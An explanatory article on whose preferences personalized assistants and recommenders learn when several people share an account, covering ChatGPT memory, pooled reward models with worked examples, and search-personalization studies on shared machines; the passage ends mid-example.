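# Whose preferences a personalized AI assistant learns when people share accounts and devices

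## What does a personalized assistant learn, and from whom?

A personalized assistant is a program that adapts its answers to the person using it. Smart speakers and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT do this, and the recommender systems of streaming services and online shops did it long before them. The program collects ratings, clicks, searches and, increasingly, the text of earlier conversations through an account or a device, and uses them to infer what its user wants. Designers usually assume that each account has one user. When several people share an account, the program combines their behaviour into a single profile of "the user".

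Researchers in recommender systems and web search have studied this problem for about two decades. They use the term "shared account" for an account or device that more than one person uses. Most research on assistants built on large language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

Consider a household with one paid assistant account. Ruth pays for it and uses it on her phone. Her son Tom, who is fifteen, uses it on the family tablet, where Ruth once logged in and never logged out. Anders, a friend staying for the week, talks to it on the same tablet in the kitchen. On Monday Ruth asks for a week of vegetarian dinners and mentions that her doctor wants her to eat less salt. On Tuesday Tom asks for help with balancing chemical equations, tells the assistant to keep its answers short, and wants to know the most frightening films of the year. On Wednesday Anders asks where he can get a good steak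 nearby and adds that he is allergic to peanuts. By Thursday the account might hold notes like these:

- The user is vegetarian and wants to eat less salt.
- The user is studying chemistry and prefers short answers.
- The user likes horror films.
- The user enjoys steak and is allergic to peanuts.

Each note is correct about someone, but none identifies that person. The household is hypothetical, but interviewers have met real ones much like it. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reports interviews with 31 people in Saudi Arabia, eight of them children. One child used a mother's account, and a seven-year-old shared ChatGPT with her mother, brother and sister.

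### Three ways of learning a preference

A preference model here means any learned representation that a system uses to predict what someone wants. The notes on Ruth's account are one kind. Two other kinds are older, and most of the evidence on shared accounts comes from the first of those two.

That first kind predicts ratings or choices from a user profile. A streaming service has a large and mostly empty table, with a row for each account and a column for each film, and it wants to fill in the gaps. One common method, matrix factorization, gives every account and every film a short list of numbers and then computes

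predicted rating = overall average + account offset + film offset + (p · q)

Here p is the account's list and q is the film's, and the dot means the service multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The offsets adjust for accounts with generous ratings and films that nearly everyone likes. Suppose the first number stands for how frightening a film is and the second for how slow it is. (In practice the method finds the numbers itself, and they rarely have such clear meanings.) A film at (0.8, 0.2) and an account at (1.0, −0.5) give 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. With an average of 3.5 and no offsets, the service predicts 4.2 stars. To find the numbers, the service starts from arbitrary values, compares its predictions with actual ratings, and adjusts the values to reduce the squared error. Many services use clicks or viewing time instead of stars, but the structure is much the same. The row belongs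 to the account, so Tom's five-star rating of one horror film and Ruth's one-star rating of another both affect the same list of numbers.

A reward model learns from comparisons instead. Someone sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model is a function r that gives any answer a single score, and the usual way of fitting it, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that

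probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. The developer fits the model by choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually the comparisons come from many raters, and the same reward model is used for everyone. A personalized version would fit the scores, or some adjustment to them, to the choices made through one account. If Tom and Ruth share that account, and Tom always picks the short answer while Ruth always picks the thorough one, a single function has to fit both people's choices.

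The third mechanism is memory, which is text that an assistant stores from past conversations and later adds to its prompt (everything the model reads before it answers). Memory doesn't change the model's internal numbers. During or after a conversation, the software writes down details that look useful, either as separate sentences or as a running summary. When someone opens a new chat, the software inserts some of that text ahead of the new question. If the inserted text includes "the user is vegetarian", the model treats it much as if the person had just typed it and suggests a vegetarian menu.

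Memory differs from the other two in ways that matter for a shared account. People can read and correct a note, but they can hardly do so with a row of numbers. However, one sentence from a guest may be enough to change an answer that someone else receives a month later, whereas a rating profile usually needs much more evidence before it changes much.

### How memory works in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. The company's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, compared the first version to a notebook in which users could jot things down, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (July 2025). In April 2025 OpenAI extended memory to all of a user's past chats. The developer Simon Willison then got ChatGPT to print the detailed summary it kept of his earlier conversations. According to Willison (2025), in *I really don’t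 like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, ChatGPT inserted this summary at the start of each new conversation. It covered the style of answer he liked, his programming interests, the town he lived in and his fondness for pelicans, along with technical data such as his device, the local hour and the name on his account. Nearly all the entries he reproduced refer to a single person, "User" or "the user", so if several people shared an account, the summary would treat them as one.

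ChatGPT's memory can now draw on more material, depending on plan and region. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files in the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. What OpenAI calls improved memory continually updates a broad summary of relevant context. Where the option exists, users can switch back to an older system that keeps a list of separate items. ChatGPT searches the history only when earlier context seems likely to help. It can also use what it has stored to refine web searches, and OpenAI gives the example of adding a dietary preference to a restaurant search. If Anders looked for steak on Ruth's account, ChatGPT could add her vegetarianism to the search.

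Parts of the design make a mixed record hard to notice or undo. The summary that users can inspect is high-level and may leave things out, so Ruth could not rely on it to show her everything that came from Tom. Saved memories are also stored separately from the chats that produced them, so if Anders deletes his conversation before he goes home, a saved note about his allergy can remain.

The settings that OpenAI describes apply to an account, a workspace, a project or a single chat, and none applies to a person within an account. ChatGPT may also use the account name when it seems relevant, so on the family tablet it could call Tom "Ruth". It is a fairly safe inference that memory is tied to the login rather than the person. OpenAI's staff describe the feature in terms of "you", which on a shared account means anyone who can open the app. Wadsworth Kaplan told Axios that it was meant to give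 ChatGPT "a sense of who you are", and her colleague Samir Ahmed said that "your memories are only visible to you".

### The single-user assumption

Assistants are designed around one person at deeper levels than the account. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies published between 2023 and September 2026 and named this design the single-user assumption, meaning that an assistant's information and authority are organized around one primary user. They found it in the chat format, the context given to the model and the training objective.

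*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical side. A chat reaches a language model as a series of messages, each with a role attached. The standard roles are the system (the developer's instructions), the user and the assistant. Some formats add a developer role, but it doesn't distinguish one end user from another. When several people take part, their words normally all go into the single user role, and the model sees their names only if the text includes them. Training doesn't separate users either. The model learns one way of responding to a given context, and human feedback is usually reduced to one score per answer.

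Yang and colleagues set out what a design for several people would need instead. With one user, the assistant looks for the action a with the highest utility u(a). With N users, each has a utility function of their own, and the assistant should maximize

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

subject to rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. The weights w say how much each person counts, and they have to come from outside the model. Nobody in Ruth's household has ever set such weights, and the assistant has no separate U for Ruth, Tom and Anders in the first place.

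An assistant can still struggle to serve several people when each message names its speaker. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on messages that stated who was speaking, and found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when the users' aims conflicted. The users were simulated office colleagues with ranks and access rights, and the tasks measured whether models followed explicit rules about those ranks and rights. The results therefore bear only indirectly on a family, where ranks are vaguer and the assistant has to learn preferences as it goes. But a household assistant often has a harder starting point, since its messages may not identify the speaker.

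The review also suggests that evidence on homes is thin. Chen and colleagues identified 118 separate risks in the 58 studies. Six arose in households and families, compared with 31 in companies and other organizations and eight in shared accounts, shared conversations or customized assistants. Four of the studies directly describe the problem in this household: a shared assistant attaches one person's history to another and personalizes wrongly, whether at home, in care settings or in cars. The original studies had their own evidence, such as interviews or experiments, for 94 of the risks, and the other 24 were conceptual. Because the review included only studies that traced a risk to the involvement of more than one person, it is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

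The stakes are also rising because personal agents now send email and buy things through the accounts users connect to them.

### Why people share an account

The fullest account of shared chatbot subscriptions is a South Korean study, *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 245 adults who shared a subscription and interviewed 36 people. Of the survey respondents, 45% shared with family members, 26% with friends, 23% with coworkers and 8% with strangers. The average group had about three people and the largest had 20. About one in five respondents did not know exactly how many others were on the account.

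The researchers sort these arrangements by whether the account's owner also uses it and whether the users split the fee. Ruth's household is the type where the owner uses the account, pays the whole fee and lets others use it as a favour. One owner in the study had recommended the service to a friend, heard that $20 a month was too much, and offered to share. In other groups the owner also uses the account, but everyone pays a share. One student joined such a group through a post on a university message board. Other accounts have owners who don't use them. Some companies buy one subscription for a team of five or a department of thirty, and commercial platforms match strangers into groups and send them login details. A few participants preferred sharing with strangers because they felt less self-conscious than they would with friends.

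People shared accounts before chatbots existed. Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!*, interviewed people who shared accounts on Netflix and similar streaming services, and found the same two motives, doing family and friends a favour and saving money. Those services let each person have a profile inside the account. People now share chatbot accounts too, although Song and colleagues point out that chatbots support only single-user accounts. OpenAI's terms forbid account sharing, but this appears to have had little effect on the participants.

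Sharing also changes what people type, and therefore what an assistant can learn from. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted looking at other people's chats. Knowing that others could do the same, participants made their wording more polite, left out sensitive details, deleted conversations or took private questions to a free account of their own. An assistant on a shared account may thus see a mixture of several people, all of them guarded. One participant, however, noticed that a co-user, a mathematician, introduced himself in his prompts, and began stating a name and field of study at the start of chats so that personalization would work for them too. This introduction is an improvised owner label, meaning words that identify which person a piece of information belongs to. The study did not test whether it improved the answers.

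These are self-reports from a sample in one country that grew from the researchers' own contacts, social media posts and university message boards. The types of sharing probably apply to other groups better than the percentages do.

As for how common sharing is, there appears to be no survey that counts the people behind each AI account. Song and colleagues recruited sharers only, so their data cannot supply a rate. The nearest figures measure something else:

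| Source | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) | 26% of US AI users aged 9 to 17 use it on a shared family device; 37% at ages 9 to 12 | Whether each child has a separate login |
| Pew Research Center (2026) | About a third of Americans have a smart speaker | How many people talk to it |
| Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* | 2.9% of Americans pay for AI, from card data on 174 million consumers | How many people use each subscription |

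The first of these comes closest to Tom's situation, and it suggests that the arrangement is common, at least among younger children. The gap between the 2.9% who pay and the roughly half of US adults who, according to Pew Research Center, use chatbots does not show that people share accounts, because many people use free versions. Web search offers better data. In one US panel, over half of the machine identifiers covered several searchers, but nobody has shown that the same is true of chatbot accounts.

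### When "the user" is not one person

The single-user assumption can fail in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

People may take turns using a shared account. Ruth writes on Monday and Tom on Tuesday, in separate chats. Each chat has one author and makes sense on its own. The software mixes the two people's information later, when it summarizes the chats together or brings a detail from one into another. Most of the subscriptions Song and colleagues studied work like this, and so do the shared profiles of recommender systems.

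People may also use a shared assistant at the same time. When Ruth, Tom and Anders plan dinner aloud in the kitchen, one conversation contains three sets of wishes, some of which conflict. The assistant has to follow who is speaking from one sentence to the next. Chen and colleagues include cases in which a voice assistant mistook a bystander for its primary user, and the bystander's remark changed the request. A guest can affect the account this way without meaning to use it.

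Finally, a single user may want different things at different times. Willison asks ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and also uses it for serious programming, and he did not want the costume request to affect the programming. Axios calls this mixing of work, family and hobbies in one profile "context collapse". What a person wants can also change permanently. The Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the portrait included a wedding ring although the marriage was over. A mood-dependent preference, which changes with a person's emotional state or situation, is as much that person's own as a steady preference is.

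The record alone may not show whether a week of horror films followed by a week of quiet dramas came from Tom and then Ruth, or from Ruth in two different moods. Attribution is the task of deciding which person produced a given rating, query or message. A system can err by crediting Tom's request to Ruth, merging them into one user, or splitting Ruth into two users because she watches different things at the weekend.

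## What happens when one preference model is fitted to two people?

A system that treats Ruth and Tom as one user fits a single preference model to all the data from their account. That model can learn an average that suits neither of them, match the preferences of whichever of them uses the account more, or produce no ranking at all.

### Averaging

Suppose Tom gives every action film five stars and every romance one star, Ruth does the reverse, and both rate the same number of films of each kind. For action films, the streaming service wants the single prediction c that makes the squared error as small as possible. Half the ratings are 5 and half are 1, so the average squared error is

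½(5 − c)² + ½(1 − c)² = (c − 3)² + 4

The best choice is c = 3, and the same calculation gives 3 for romances. The service therefore predicts three stars for every film and is wrong by two stars each time. More ratings don't reduce this error, because the 4 at the end of the formula stays the same no matter how many films the two people rate.

Matrix factorization gives the same result. Suppose each film's list q is a single number, +1 for action and −1 for romance, and the overall average rating is 3. On separate accounts, Tom's p would be +2 and Ruth's −2. The best p for their shared account is 0, which is also what someone who likes all films equally would get. A longer list wouldn't fix this, because the account would still get only one prediction for each film.

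Real households may not rate so evenly, because people mostly watch what they expect to enjoy. If Tom rates only action films and Ruth only romances, all with five stars, the pooled model can fit every rating perfectly by predicting five stars for both genres. The service will then recommend action films to Ruth, predicting five stars for films she would give one. The model's zero error on past ratings gives no sign that two people use the account.

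### Dominance

An average moves toward whoever supplies more of the data. If Tom contributes four fifths of the ratings in the first example, the prediction for action films rises to 4.2, which is wrong by 0.8 for Tom and by 3.2 for Ruth.

Comparisons between answers behave in a similar way. The usual formula for fitting reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also works in reverse, from choices to scores. If someone chooses a formal answer over a casual one with probability p, then

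score gap = r(formal) − r(casual) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose Ruth chooses the formal answer with probability 0.9 and Tom chooses it with probability 0.1. Their true gaps are +2.20 and −2.20. If each makes half of the choices, the formal answer is chosen half the time and the pooled gap is 0. If Ruth makes 80% of the choices, the formal answer is chosen with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the pooled gap is about 1.05.

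| Ruth's share of the choices | Formal answer wins | Pooled gap | Average of the true gaps, weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 1.98 |

When Ruth is the dominant user, meaning the person who produces most of the activity, the gap is positive and training pushes the assistant toward formal answers. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer will then match Ruth's choice nine times in ten and Tom's one time in ten, whether Ruth's share is 60% or 95%.

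In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) fitted one reward model to five simulated users, who each ranked five places where a robot could put a bowl in a simulated home. Most of the users ranked the desk first, and the model learned to favour the desk and ignore the other places.

Giving each style some of the time doesn't solve the problem either. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% unhappy every time, while mixing the answers in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The paper also shows that a system that learns who the user is before it chooses can never do worse on average. In the household,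 where Ruth makes 80% of the requests, knowing who is asking would let the system match that person's choice 90% of the time instead of 74%. If the two people made equal numbers of requests, the rate would rise from 50% to 90%. Identifying the user therefore helps most when two people use the account equally and disagree firmly.

### Is the pooled result at least a fair compromise?

A family might accept one setting for everyone, as it does with a thermostat, but the pooled model doesn't reliably find a fair one. In every uneven row of the table, the pooled gap is smaller than the weighted average of Ruth's and Tom's own gaps. This happens because choice probabilities level off. Someone with a gap of 3 already chooses the same answer 95% of the time, so someone who feels twice as strongly chooses it only slightly more often. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same flaw in the standard method,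 which can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones.

This can change which answer comes first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
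| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium answer has the lowest average reward, but the pooled fit ranks it first because two of the three groups mildly prefer it to the short one, and two of the three mildly prefer it to the long one. Shirali and colleagues prove that with enough data the pooled ranking follows the Borda count, which is how often an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. Their proof covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and they say similar conclusions hold for reward models.

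A Borda count depends on which alternatives people saw. In another of their examples, with two groups and three answers, raising the third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated scores for 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that a change in sampling could alter the ranking in 306 of them and the top choice in 136. The compromise on a shared account may therefore depend partly on which answers the assistant happened to offer.

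Shirali and colleagues also prove that no amount of anonymous comparison data is enough to learn the ranking by average reward. Knowing only which pairs of choices came from the same person allows a better approximation, but a shared account doesn't provide that information.

### Incoherence

Suppose Ruth and Tom compare three answers, x, y and z. Ruth prefers x to y and y to z, while Tom prefers z to x. Each is consistent, but their combined choices form a cycle. A single list of scores would need r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x), which is impossible. If all three comparisons occur equally often, every answer wins as often as it loses, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for each pair. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives another table of preferences among three options that DPO can't reproduce,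 because DPO assumes that an underlying score exists.

This cycle arises because Ruth and Tom compared different pairs of answers. If both had compared every pair, and each had made the same choice every time a pair came up, there would have been no cycle, because any disagreement would have produced a tie or the choice of whoever answered more often. Three people can produce a cycle even when everyone compares every pair. If Ruth ranks the answers x, y, z, Tom ranks them y, z, x and Anders ranks them z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

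A pooled target is incoherent when no list of scores can match even which answer the combined choices favor in each pair. With the formal and casual answers, the pooled model still has a coherent target. That target is a compromise when Ruth and Tom are evenly matched, and it is close to Ruth's own view when she dominates.

A milder misfit falls between these cases, when the two people's preferences agree in direction but differ in strength. Suppose Ruth scores x 2.20 above y and y 2.20 above z, while Tom is indifferent among the three. With equal data from each person, x beats y with probability 0.70, and y beats z with the same probability, so each gap is 0.85. A single list of scores then requires a gap of 1.69 between x and z, but the real mixture gives only 1.07. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error of this kind whenever the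 data mix groups with different average preferences. The minimum error grows as the groups' preferences move apart, and a more elaborate scoring function cannot remove it.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

If the data compare only one pair of answers, a single preference model can fit them perfectly, so the fit won't show whether two people made the choices. If the formal answer wins half the time, for example, Ruth and Tom may firmly disagree, one person may be undecided, or nobody may care and the app forced a choice.

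Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't tell these situations apart. The choices reveal the overall lean, but not how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. An option to abstain would reveal indifference. To detect lasting differences, the researcher asks the same person the same question twice and compares two rates:

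- how often two choices by the same person conflict
- how often two choices drawn at random from everyone conflict

With the earlier numbers, two of Ruth's choices conflict 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and so do two of Tom's. If their choices are mixed evenly, two drawn at random conflict 50% of the time. The additional 32 percentage points come from disagreement between Ruth and Tom.

The test requires knowing that both answers came from one person. If the developer treats the account as one person but either Ruth or Tom may answer each time, repeated answers will conflict 50% of the time, as an undecided person's would. The developer would then mistake two people with firm preferences for one undecided person.

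### How personalized reward models separate people

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard reward model assumes the same choice probabilities no matter who supplies the label. Personalized reward models drop this assumption. They learn from many people at once but keep something separate for each person.

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning, an early and influential version for language models. An encoder reads a small reference set, typically two to eight comparisons that one person has made, and turns it into a short list of numbers, z, with a measure of their uncertainty. A reward model then scores each answer given z, so the same answer can score high for Ruth and low for Tom. Training adjusts both the encoder and the reward model until z helps predict the person's other choices. Researchers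 call this a latent-variable method because z isn't directly observable.

Poddar and colleagues tested this with two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who preferred the more honest answer. The test used only pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed. A single model fitted to both users, based on the small language model GPT-2, predicted their choices correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A model that adapted its predictions to each user was correct 75% of the time.

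Factorized methods store less for each person. They assume that everyone judges answers by the same features, such as brevity or formality, and differs only in how much each feature counts:

r(answer, person) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer) + … + w_Kφ_K(answer)

The system learns the features φ from everyone and the weights w from one person. When a new user arrives, Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind freeze the features and fit only the weights, which takes a few examples. A more recent version, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), represents each user as a region in a space of preferences rather than a point, and derives the weights from how close that region is to several shared styles.

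The benefit of modeling people separately depends on how much they disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets and found differences of up to 36% between them when users strongly disagreed. Training a separate reward model for each person already worked well. In one dataset, however, five real annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to personalize. A household whose members mostly agree would therefore lose little by sharing one preference model. Personalization also lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

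### The one-person assumption

All of these methods require choices to be grouped by the person, or type of person, who made them. Poddar and colleagues say their only requirement beyond ordinary training data is a set of comparisons from the same annotator. Barreto and colleagues require a rater identifier on each comparison. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, and relies on identifiers that stay the same over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a model that infers preferences from examples in its input, all of which come from one fixed type of person.

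This requirement is easy to meet in a research dataset, because the organizers know which annotator made each choice. A commercial assistant would most naturally group choices by account instead. The reference set for Ruth's account would contain her choices, Tom's and perhaps some of Anders's, and the method would infer one set of preferences from all of them. The result would again be a pooled model, but for one household rather than the whole population.

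The method by Lee and colleagues shows how this could also produce false confidence. It turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's position with a variance, and combines them by the rule

combined variance = 1 / (sum of 1/variance over all comparisons)

If four of Ruth's choices each point to +1 and four of Tom's each point to −1, all with a variance of 1, the combined position is 0 and the combined variance is 1/8. With forty choices from each of them, the position is still 0 and the variance falls to 1/80. More data therefore makes the estimate more precise, even though it matches neither person. The later steps offer some protection, because a position between two styles spreads the weights over both, and the training loss tones down predictions on which the styles disagree. This makes the scores less extreme but doesn't recover what Ruth or Tom wants.

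Poddar and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test by flipping some of the answers in the reference sets after training. Their method still beat the pooled model with 25% of the answers flipped, but did no better than it with 50% flipped. The researchers intended the flips to represent noise, but when two users disagree on every question, a flipped answer is what the other user would have said. For such a pair, the result suggests that a user who gave 75% of the answers on a shared account would keep much of the benefit of personalization, while two users who each gave half would lose it. In the first case, the other user would fare worse, because 75% of the reference answers would be wrong for them. The users were simulated, and real co-users agree about many things, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

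### Can a system separate people without knowing who they are?

Some methods work without a record of who made each choice. A mixture model assumes that each choice came from one of several hidden groups, each with its own reward function, and estimates the reward functions and each group's share of the choices together. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a toy experiment in which a two-part mixture recovered the separate preferences of two annotators from comparisons that didn't identify which annotator made them. In principle, a company could do the same with Ruth's account.

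The experiment used a correct model of how the two annotators made their choices. Without one, pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to identify two people's preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers x, y, z and the other ranks them z, y, x. Every comparison then splits evenly. The same happens if the rankings are y, x, z and z, x, y, so unlabelled comparisons can't show which pair of people shares the account. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that three-way preferences are necessary for this reason. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which comes from robotics, proposes asking people for full rankings, which would distinguish the two pairs of people in this example. However, chat users rarely rank anything.

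Even if a model separates two people's preferences perfectly, the assistant must still decide whose preferences apply now. Shen and colleagues offer the most practical mixture method of this group. It learns several reward functions from unlabelled comparisons and weights them according to the prompt. A second stage refines the weights with about 50 examples per criterion, whose prompts describe what the user wants. On a test set with nine criteria, including clarity, humor and factual accuracy, average accuracy rose from 66% with a single reward function to 82%.

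For Ruth's household, this would help when the topic indicates who is asking. A question about balancing equations probably comes from Tom, and one about low-salt dinners from Ruth. But if both ask how vaccines work, the prompt is the same and so are the weights. If the reward function that fits Ruth and the one that fits Tom have equal weights, the assistant predicts a 50% chance that the asker wants a formal answer, just as the pooled model did. The second stage could break the tie only if the prompt also described what the asker wanted. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on explicit and partly synthetic context, whereas real users often leave their intent unstated.

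The hidden groups also may not correspond to people. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the reward functions specialized in different qualities of an answer, and one person can want different qualities at different times, such as humor on Saturday and factual accuracy on Monday. A two-part mixture fitted to Ruth's account might separate Ruth's preferences from Tom's, or it might separate work from leisure, with some of each person's preferences in both parts.

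## How much do recommendations and search suffer when people are mixed?

Researchers can't measure how much mixing people together worsens recommendations and search in practice unless they know who did what, and most services never record that. The best measurement comes from web search, where a market research panel recorded who made each search.

In *Personalizing Search on Shared Devices*, White and Awadallah (2015) ran an oracle study, which gives a system each user's true identity to measure the most that attribution could gain. Their logs came from the analytics company comScore, whose US panel members had installed monitoring software on their computers. Panel members had to indicate in the software who was searching, so every search had labels for both the machine and the person.

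The researchers used search logs from January to June 2013 as the history and logs from July as the test. They kept 28,003 fairly busy machines, each with at least 100 clicks on search results in the first six months and at least 15 in July. Over the six months, 66% of these machines had more than one searcher, compared with 44% over a single month, so a system that keeps a longer history is more likely to be mixing people.

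The researchers built an interest model from each history, listing topics and the share of clicks each received. The paper illustrates the problem with three fictitious people who share one machine. Tennis is the machine's top topic, with 33% of the weight, so a pooled model would predict tennis for all three. But tennis is the top topic for only one of them. Another cares most about social issues, and the third makes 75% of their clicks on football and none on tennis.

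For each July search on a shared machine, White and Awadallah compared how well two models predicted the topic of the result the person clicked. The pooled model was built from everything done on that machine, and the per-person model only from the searcher's own history. The researchers ran the comparison once with the whole history and once with only task-related history, meaning earlier searches that shared at least one significant word with the new one.

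They scored the predictions on four measures, and the table below gives three of them. Precision is how often the model's top topic was right. Recall is how often the right topic was among its top predictions, up to ten. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

| History used | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
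| All activity | Pooled | 0.179 | 0.820 | 0.294 |
| All activity | Per-person | 0.206 | 0.781 | 0.326 |
| Task-related | Pooled | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.676 |
| Task-related | Per-person | 0.892 | 0.732 | 0.804 |

Knowing who was searching raised F1 by 11% with the whole history and by 19% with task-related history. The improvement came from precision, while recall fell slightly, probably because the pooled history includes other people's history as well as the person's own, which gives the right topic more chances to appear in the list. A pooled profile usually still includes what the person wants, but it often ranks someone else's interest higher.

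Both models did much better with task-related history. Part of that difference may reflect easier searches, since the second test covered only the 135,075 searches that had a related earlier search, while the first covered 442,690. Identity still mattered after filtering by topic. If Ruth has searched for Jaguar cars and Tom for jaguars in the rainforest, a new search for "jaguar" matches both histories, and the system would need to know who typed it to choose the right one.

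The gain also depended on how finely the researchers divided the topics. It fell from 19% to 10% when they counted only broad categories such as Sports. People who share a machine may be interested in the same broad subject but want different things within it.

### Why this is an upper limit

A real system would have to infer who is searching, and it would sometimes be wrong. It might add some of Tom's searches to Ruth's model, or use Ruth's model when Tom is at the keyboard. Either mistake would reduce the gain, so 11% and 19% are the most that switching to per-person models could have achieved in this test. A system that predicted something other than topics, or described interests in more detail, might have gained more or less. The labels also depended on panel members telling the software when they took over the computer, so if someone forgot, even the "perfect" attribution contained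 errors.

In *Enhancing Personalization via Search Activity Attribution*, Singla, White and colleagues (2014) had already tested the realistic case, in which the system has to infer who is searching. They trained models to assign the searches on a shared machine to its different users, then added this information to existing personalization methods that had identified only the machine. This improved the results, so attribution doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. However, their system reordered search results instead of predicting topics, so the two studies can't show how much of the 19% would remain when identities are inferred.

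### Who gains from being separated

People who share a machine rarely search on it equally often. White and Awadallah found that on machines with two searchers, the busier one made 83% of the searches on average. The busiest of three searchers made 74%, and the busiest of five made 61%.

A per-person model helped most for people who supplied about 40% to 60% of the activity on their machine. It had almost no benefit for those who supplied 80% or more, because the pooled model was already close to a model of them.

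The benefit was also below its peak for people with small shares of the activity, and White and Awadallah suggest that they may have too little history for a good model of their own. The pooled model mostly describes someone else, while the per-person model has little data. Pooling may therefore do a less active person substantial harm even when attribution brings only a small gain, because separating the histories may not be enough to repair that harm.

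Two design choices affect how to read the study's average gain. The researchers tested at most ten searches per person so that very active people wouldn't dominate the score. Counting every search would have given the dominant users more weight and probably made the average gain smaller. The researchers also included only searches for which both the machine and the person had some usable history, so they didn't test newcomers like Anders, whose first search would be personalized using a profile made entirely by other people.

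The gain grew with the number of people on the machine and with the variety of topics in the pooled history. News and social issues benefited most, perhaps because several people in a household follow them but prefer different sources or viewpoints. Adult content and material for children and teenagers benefited least. White and Awadallah attribute this to the fact that only some members of a household look for such things, so the pooled history on these subjects already comes from the people who search for them. By the same logic, a search engine could answer Tom's chemistry questions well from a pooled history if nobody else in the house asked about chemistry.

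### Choosing between the two models

In a separate set of 132,887 searches from 1,000 machines, the per-person and pooled models tied 70% of the time. The per-person model did better in 21% of searches and the pooled model in 9%. The pooled model can do better when a person has little relevant history and the rest of the household has similar interests.

White and Awadallah therefore trained a classifier to decide for each search whether to use the per-person model. The most informative of its six features were the variety of topics on the machine, the share of the machine's history that came from the current searcher, and the topic of the search. The classifier made the right decision 92% of the time. Always using the pooled model would have been right 79% of the time, counting ties as correct.

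| How the system chose a model | F1 gain over pooled, all activity | F1 gain over pooled, task-related |
|---|---|---|
| Always per-person | 10.9% | 19.0% |
| Classifier decides | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Perfect choice every time | 18.6% | 26.1% |

The classifier beat the policy of always separating people, which suggests that a household's pooled history is worth keeping as a fallback. However, it relied on the searcher's true identity to calculate that person's share of the history and to select the right model, so its results are also an upper limit for a system that has to guess who is searching.

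### Recommenders that resist mixing, up to a point

The evidence on recommender systems is less direct, because their data rarely show who was watching or buying. The results suggest that how much mixing people harms recommendations depends on the recommendation method.

*Quantifying the multi-user account problem for collaborative filtering based recommender systems* (Edwards, 2009), a master's-style report from the University of Texas, compared how shared accounts affect two common recommendation methods. User-based filtering finds accounts with similar ratings and predicts from what their owners liked. Item-based filtering predicts from the account's own ratings of similar items. Shared accounts significantly degraded the user-based predictions but had little effect on the item-based ones.

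A small example suggests why. Suppose Tom has watched ten horror films and Ruth ten dramas, and the service measures the similarity of two accounts as

films in common / √(films on the first account × films on the second)

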